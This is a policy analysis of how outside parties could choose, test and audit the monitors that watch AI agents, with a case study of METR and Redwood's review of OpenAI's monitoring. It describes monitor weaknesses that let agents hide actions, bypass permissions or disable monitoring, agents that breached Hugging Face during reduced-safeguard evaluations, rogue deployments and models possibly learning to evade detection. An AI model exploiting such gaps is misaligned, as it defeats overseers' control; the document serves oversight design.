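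Random assignment leaves less to lobby for, because lobbying can't change the result of a draw. Lobbying would probably shift to the rules on which suppliers may enter the draw and how much work each gets. In Gujarat, the researchers assigned plants to auditors in proportion to the auditors' capacity. Under that rule, three suppliers with 95% of the market's capacity would get about 95% of the work. A regulator could reserve a tenth of the low-risk work for new suppliers so they could build a record that others can judge. For the same purpose, Dyess suggests a fund to help smaller rating agencies gain experience.

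The people who choose the monitors could also represent those whom misconduct hurts. The proposed American board would have shifted power from issuers to investors, and Dyess considers rotating members with term limits as a way to include groups the board would otherwise leave out. For bank agents, seats could go to consumer groups and small suppliers as well as banks. Any such board should publish each approved monitor's results on planted cases, so that outsiders can see if it keeps choosing a poor one. Separating the people who choose the monitors from those who test them would also help.

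An operator's own staff have an even stronger reason than a regulator to please the operator, so the possibility of regulatory capture isn't by itself a reason to let operators choose their monitors. But a captured regulator can lower the standard for every operator at once, and its approval may make a bad monitor look respectable.

### Who is liable for a missed case

When an outside party designates the monitor, the operator has an excuse if something goes wrong. If the bank's agent paid $40,000 to the wrong company and the assigned monitor didn't flag it, the bank could argue that it had used the monitor it was told to use. The regulator would say it had only approved the supplier, and the supplier would say no monitor catches everything.

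Reed and colleagues show how following official guidance can weaken a duty that appears strict. Regulators often state or imply in their enforcement policies that a firm that followed the guidance will only have to fix the problem going forward. A bank that counted on this treatment would expect to bear less of the harm its agent caused, so it would have less reason to improve the agent.

The simplest reply is a law stating that using a designated monitor doesn't reduce the operator's liability, since the operator still decides what the agent may do and can stop it. Data protection regulators have taken a similar position. When the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters, it argued that no person had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence and held that whoever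 uses such a system is responsible for its results.

The supplier should still be responsible for its own faults, such as running the wrong version or losing transcripts. Reed and colleagues favour dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew and could have prevented, while the regulated firm remains primarily responsible. The supplier's contract would have to state what the supplier is responsible for, because it may not be liable for a wrong verdict under general law. Dyess notes that American rating agencies have avoided liability for inaccurate ratings by invoking free speech.

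Under strict liability, good monitoring creates evidence against the operator. A firm can claim that it didn't know about a problem if it monitors little, but not if it monitors thoroughly. A finding made for one regulator may also reveal breaches of several other laws. Sending flags to an outside party prevents operators from staying ignorant, but it may lead them to withhold records instead. Lower penalties for firms that report problems promptly would give them a reason to cooperate. The British data protection regulator already takes self-reporting into account.

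### Government access to transcripts

A regulator-run monitor would show the government details of ordinary business that it doesn't see now, such as invoices that reveal who buys from whom. If the same system covered agents that answer email or book medical appointments, it would read much more personal material. Someone could also change a few lines in the monitor's written description of misconduct to make it search for payments to a newspaper or a political campaign.

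The regulator could supervise the bank without receiving every transcript, though, if the monitor ran on the bank's own machines and sent out only flagged cases. In the invented month from the first section, the regulator would receive about 4% of the transcripts, most of them harmless. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would receive about one in a thousand.

Even with a limited flow, someone could still change what the monitor looks for. To guard against this, the law could restrict the monitor to listed kinds of misconduct, require the regulator to publish every change to the description, and forbid the regulator to pass flags to the police or tax authorities without a court order. The bank could check that the description on its machines matched the published one. Publishing every detail would help people evade the monitor, so an independent judge or inspector might have to review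 some details in private.

Random assignment and licensed bodies offer more protection, because a private organisation receives the flags first. But a government can pressure a body it licenses, and the body could misuse the transcripts commercially. Countries with weak courts probably shouldn't let a regulator run the monitor.

### When the outside monitor becomes a formality

An operator can install and pay for a designated monitor and still ignore it. Reed and colleagues warn that oversight of AI can turn into formal compliance with no real control. They similarly criticise the AI Act because its detailed procedures let a regulator check that testing and documentation took place without asking whether they made the system safer.

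Plants and auditors in Gujarat told Duflo and colleagues that under the old audit system, a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, far less than taking the measurements would. The regulator thought the reports useless and barely reviewed them. Industry then sued to abolish the audit requirement, partly because the regulator wasn't acting on the reports. It lost, so the audits remained mandatory.

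Outside monitoring would need consequences for ignored flags. The operator could have a fixed time to respond to each serious flag, and the outside party could pause the agent if the operator missed the deadline. Planted test cases would show whether anyone reads the flags. If a bank's staff took less than ten seconds to dismiss a flag on a planted payment to a fake supplier, the outside party would learn more from that than from a signed statement that the bank reviews every flag.

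An operator might also stop running its own monitor once it had an official one, even if its own was better at catching mistakes that cost the operator money. The regulator should therefore let the operator keep its own monitor and require the official one only where misconduct could hurt other people. That would limit the cost, and reviewers would spend less time on flags from the official monitor that the operator has no reason to care about.

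## Letting outsiders test a monitor that the operator runs

An operator can run its own monitor and let an outside party test it. The bank in the earlier examples would still choose and adjust the monitor for its payment agent, and its customers' details would stay on its own servers. An outside tester would periodically look for misconduct that the monitor misses and report the results to the regulator. This would avoid much of the delay and missing context that come with an outside monitor, but the tester would depend on the bank for nearly everything it needs to see.

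AI developers tried several versions of this arrangement in 2026, so there is more direct evidence about it than about designated monitors, which are still mostly proposals.

### METR's reviews

Much of this testing has involved METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and assesses whether AI agents inside these companies could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small ones, but couldn't have made them highly robust against security measures and monitoring.

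For that report, METR relied partly on what the companies told it about their monitoring. According to METR's list of its own work, one of its staff also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published that result in March.

OpenAI allowed a similar review from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research sent one researcher each. The researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. The table compares the terms with those of the Frontier Risk Report.

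| | Frontier Risk Report | Review of OpenAI's monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Each company's most capable internal models, their raw chains of thought, and private information about how the company used and monitored AI | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff |
| What the company received | A private report | A private report of 61 pages |
| What the public received | A report on all four companies | A broad summary |
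| Company's control over the public version | It could redact private facts about itself but could not veto the report | It could redact sensitive information |
| Disclosure of redactions | METR noted only those it considered highly relevant to its conclusions | METR and Redwood could not independently disclose them |

The two researchers found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. They also found a possible way for coding agents to get past security limits and act with their users' full permissions. CNA adds that two settings could have switched off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI has since said it patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not checked the fixes.

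These weaknesses were in the software around the monitor, and the researchers needed OpenAI's code to find them. A test that gave the monitor planted transcripts and counted its flags would have missed all of these weaknesses, because the monitor might judge every transcript it received correctly and still never receive the ones that matter.

A review this short probably left some weaknesses undiscovered. A regulator could estimate how many by having two testers work separately. If each found six weaknesses and three were the same, the estimated total would be 6 × 6 ÷ 3 = 12. Together they would have found nine different weaknesses, leaving about three undiscovered. The true number would probably be higher, since both testers tend to find the same easy ones.

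The terms of the Frontier Risk Report also limit what readers can infer from it. Until a company approved the release of its private information, it could leave the project without public notice. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and withdrew. METR says that it needs good working relationships with the companies and that this affected its decisions. It had a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and disclosing all this counts in its favour, but a tester's wish to work with a company again may still be that company's best protection against an unwelcome report.

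### How much activity the monitor covered

In March 2026, OpenAI said its monitor covered more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic. According to CNA, METR and Redwood later estimated that only about 75% to 94% of traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring. These figures measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict.

| | OpenAI's figure | METR and Redwood's estimate |
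|---|---|---|
| Traffic counted | Internal coding agents | Internal agents running on stronger models |
| What the share describes | Traffic that the monitor covered | Traffic eligible for monitoring |
| Date | March 2026 | On and before 21 July 2026 |
| Share | More than 99.9% | About 75% to 94% |

Both figures could be correct. Suppose OpenAI's agents ran 1,000 sessions, 800 of them for coding. If the monitor covered 799 of the coding sessions and none of the others, it would cover 99.9% of coding traffic but only 79.9% of all traffic. Coverage of coding could also have fallen between March and July if staff began using new models and tools that nobody had yet connected to the monitor. The published figures can't show which explanation is right.

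The July estimate describes OpenAI's system before the expansion that was under way during the review, so current coverage may be higher. But the word "eligible" suggests that the estimate is an upper limit on coverage at the time, because a monitor can fail to read traffic it is supposed to read.

For someone worried about dangerous agents, the later estimate is more useful because it covers the most capable models, whatever they were working on, and comes from people who didn't build the monitor. Two researchers with access to internal code spent three weeks on the system and could only narrow their estimate of its coverage to a range of 19 percentage points, which suggests that the answer wasn't easy to find in OpenAI's own records.

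Gaps in coverage lower the catch rate across all the operator's agents. If a monitor catches 80% of the violations it reads, and violations are equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic, it catches about 75 of every 100 violations at 94% coverage and 60 at 75% coverage. If half of all violations happened in the unmonitored quarter of the traffic, it would catch only 40.

### The evaluations behind the Hugging Face breach

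Misconduct is probably more common in some unmonitored traffic, because work outside normal monitoring can be the riskiest. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running under reduced safeguards, and the main one was a highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these evaluations.

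OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* estimates that the monitoring system it has since deployed would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate itself, after it knew what the agents had done. The estimate also assumes that the security team would have responded in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, and that a separate security tool had alerted the company on 27 June. According to Fortune (2026), the main part of the attack began on 8 July, which was 11 days after that alert.

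A single coverage figure can hide a gap like this one. If evaluations with reduced safeguards made up 0.05% of an operator's traffic, the operator could leave all of them unmonitored and still report 99.9% coverage. This is a good reason to follow GovAI's recommendation that companies report coverage separately for each type of deployment. An outside tester should also ask for a list of everything the operator excludes from monitoring and the reason for each exclusion.

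The investigation of the breach shows how much an outsider relies on the operator even after a public failure. METR and Redwood planned two days at OpenAI but spent six over three visits, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data. They edited the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they say no other changes removed anything important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

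There was too much material for three people to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One investigator said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Outside testers therefore have to decide which model to trust to read transcripts, and someone should check that model too.

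Outside testers with limited access would also find it hard to interpret an agent's good behaviour. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that it might become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because the models could have learned to evade detection. METR says a traditional test before release can't determine whether this has happened, since a tester would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

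### Who chooses the tester

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. These "embedded evaluators" could watch a model during training, see how the company responds to its monitor's flags, and talk to the staff involved. But if the company chooses the evaluator, it can choose a lenient one, just as it could choose a lenient monitor.

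Anthropic began with the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the work will include testing Anthropic's safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, although Anthropic says the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool.

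On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting minimum conditions for independence. They wrote that an evaluator should not belong to an AI company, have other significant commercial business with one, or accept any reward that depends on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the second condition, because in December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude.

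This conflict resembles the one in India, where rating agencies were more generous to issuers that bought their other services. Accenture also earns money by helping its clients use Claude, so a damaging report on Anthropic's models could presumably hurt Accenture's sales. This doesn't show that Faculty's evaluators will be lenient. Accenture may be able to hire far more evaluators than a non-profit, and it has a reputation to protect with clients who don't use Claude.

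METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it was discussing a self-funded role at Anthropic. But David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Even without such ties, an unpaid evaluator depends on the company for access, and a rule against taking the company's money would not change that.

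The companies also have some control over what evaluators publish. The Indian Express, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. OpenAI replied that it wanted only to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. That policy could give new evaluators less freedom than established ones, even though they are also in a weaker position to object.

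In November, OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary considerably:

- **Apollo** can publish two reports, and OpenAI may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.
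- **Transluce** has six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work, and also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's monitors may have missed. A broader test of the monitors depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope.

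This is less than employee-like access. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. An engineer who knows that the monitor skips certain traffic might therefore not come forward. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

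The company has legitimate reasons for some of these limits. Its transcripts and training methods would be valuable to a rival, and evaluators can have security problems too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Escorts and company-owned devices guard against leaks but still let evaluators see the evidence. It is harder to justify letting the company decide which employees may speak on those grounds, since evaluators can sign the same confidentiality agreements as staff.

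### Rereading a random sample

Outside testers can find a broken monitor during a visit of a few weeks, but the operator may change its system the following month. An outside monitor could keep checking by reading a random sample of the operator's transcripts for problems the operator's monitor missed. The operator's monitor would still read every transcript and handle urgent cases.

Suppose 100 violations get past the operator's monitor in a month. The outside party rereads 1% of all transcripts with a monitor that catches 80% of the violations it sees. Each missed violation then has a 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008 chance of coming to light, and the chance of finding at least one is

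1 − (1 − 0.008)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

| Share of transcripts reread | Chance of finding at least one of 10 missed violations | Chance of finding at least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 55% |
| 2% | 15% | 80% |
| 5% | 34% | 98% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.98% |

Repeating the check also helps. If the operator's monitor misses 100 violations every month, a monthly 1% sample has about a 91% chance of finding at least one within three months. A large incident spread over many transcripts is easier to find than scattered violations. If an attack involved 500 transcripts, each showing recognisable misconduct, one 1% sample would have a 98% chance of catching at least one, though perhaps after the damage was done. The chance of catching a disastrous action confined to one transcript would be 0.8%, so sampling can't replace the operator's own monitor.

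The calculation assumes that the outside monitor catches 80% of the cases that the operator's monitor missed. Those cases are likely to be harder than average, and the two monitors may share blind spots. If the outside monitor caught only 40% of them, the chance of catching at least one of 100 missed violations would fall from 55% to 33%. The risk of shared blind spots is another reason to use an outside monitor from a different model family.

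Finding nothing in one month is weak evidence that the operator's monitor works. If the outside party checks a 1% sample and catches 80% of the violations in it, the operator's monitor would have to miss about 370 violations before the outside party had a 95% chance of finding at least one. Each violation the outside party finds suggests that the operator's monitor missed roughly 125, although an estimate based on one or two cases is very rough.

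Rereading a small sample takes little work. For an operator with 10 million transcripts a month, a 1% sample is 100,000. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the outside monitor would raise about 100 false alarms, which would take 25 hours to review at 15 minutes each. Far fewer sensitive records would leave the operator than if the outside monitor read everything, and none would have to leave if the outside party ran its monitor on the operator's premises.

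The outside party could also find more missed violations by sampling risky work more heavily. Suppose 500,000 of the 10 million transcripts come from evaluations and other high-risk work, and these contain 60 of the 100 missed violations. If the outside party spent half its 100,000 rereadings on this group, it would expect to find about five violations, compared with 0.8 from a uniform sample. It should still sample some of the remaining traffic, in case it is wrong about which work is risky.

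The outside party has to draw the sample itself, after the agents have finished, from a list of every session. If it drew from the monitor's own logs, the sample would leave out any session the monitor didn't cover, and so could not have included the evaluations behind the Hugging Face breach. A list based on computing or billing records would be better, because an unmonitored agent still uses processors.

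### Adding cases with known answers

Random rereading finds real misconduct, but too little to measure the monitor's catch rate accurately. To measure it accurately, the tester needs seeded cases, the planted examples of misconduct described earlier.

Tests with known answers also need harmless cases. In early work on measuring monitorability, METR (2026) had a monitor give each agent transcript a score between 0 and 1. METR then set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs, in which the agent did only its main task. Fixing the false-positive rate makes monitors easier to compare, because none can raise its catch rate just by flagging more runs. A 5% rate would be far too high for everyday use, so a tester should also measure the catch rate at the threshold the operator actually uses.

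The tester can place seeded cases where the agents work, instead of giving them directly to the monitor. For example, an agent under the tester's control could copy a fake password in each type of deployment, including evaluations with reduced safeguards. If some of those transcripts never reached the monitor, the tester would have found a gap in coverage. If the monitor covers 75% of a deployment's sessions, the chance that it would receive all of 20 seeded cases is only about 0.3%.

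Seeded cases and random rereading can also be used to check each other. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of seeded cases, and the operator's reviewers confirm 400 real violations among its flags in a month. If the monitor catches real violations at the same rate, and the reviewers recognised every one it flagged, then about 500 took place and it missed 100. Rereading a random 1% should turn up about one of those 100. If it turned up five, the original estimate would almost certainly be wrong, since chance alone would produce five or more only about once in 300 months. Perhaps the seeded cases were easier to catch than real misconduct, or the agents were misbehaving in places the monitor didn't cover.

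A convincing case seeded in a live system might lead the operator to pause a valuable training run, so someone at the company needs to know about the test and be able to call off the response. The reviewers shouldn't know, or they may look more carefully than usual. An agent that suspects a test may also behave differently, and METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. The tester can avoid this by scripting the agent's actions in advance, but a scripted transcript may be easier for the monitor to recognise than real misconduct.
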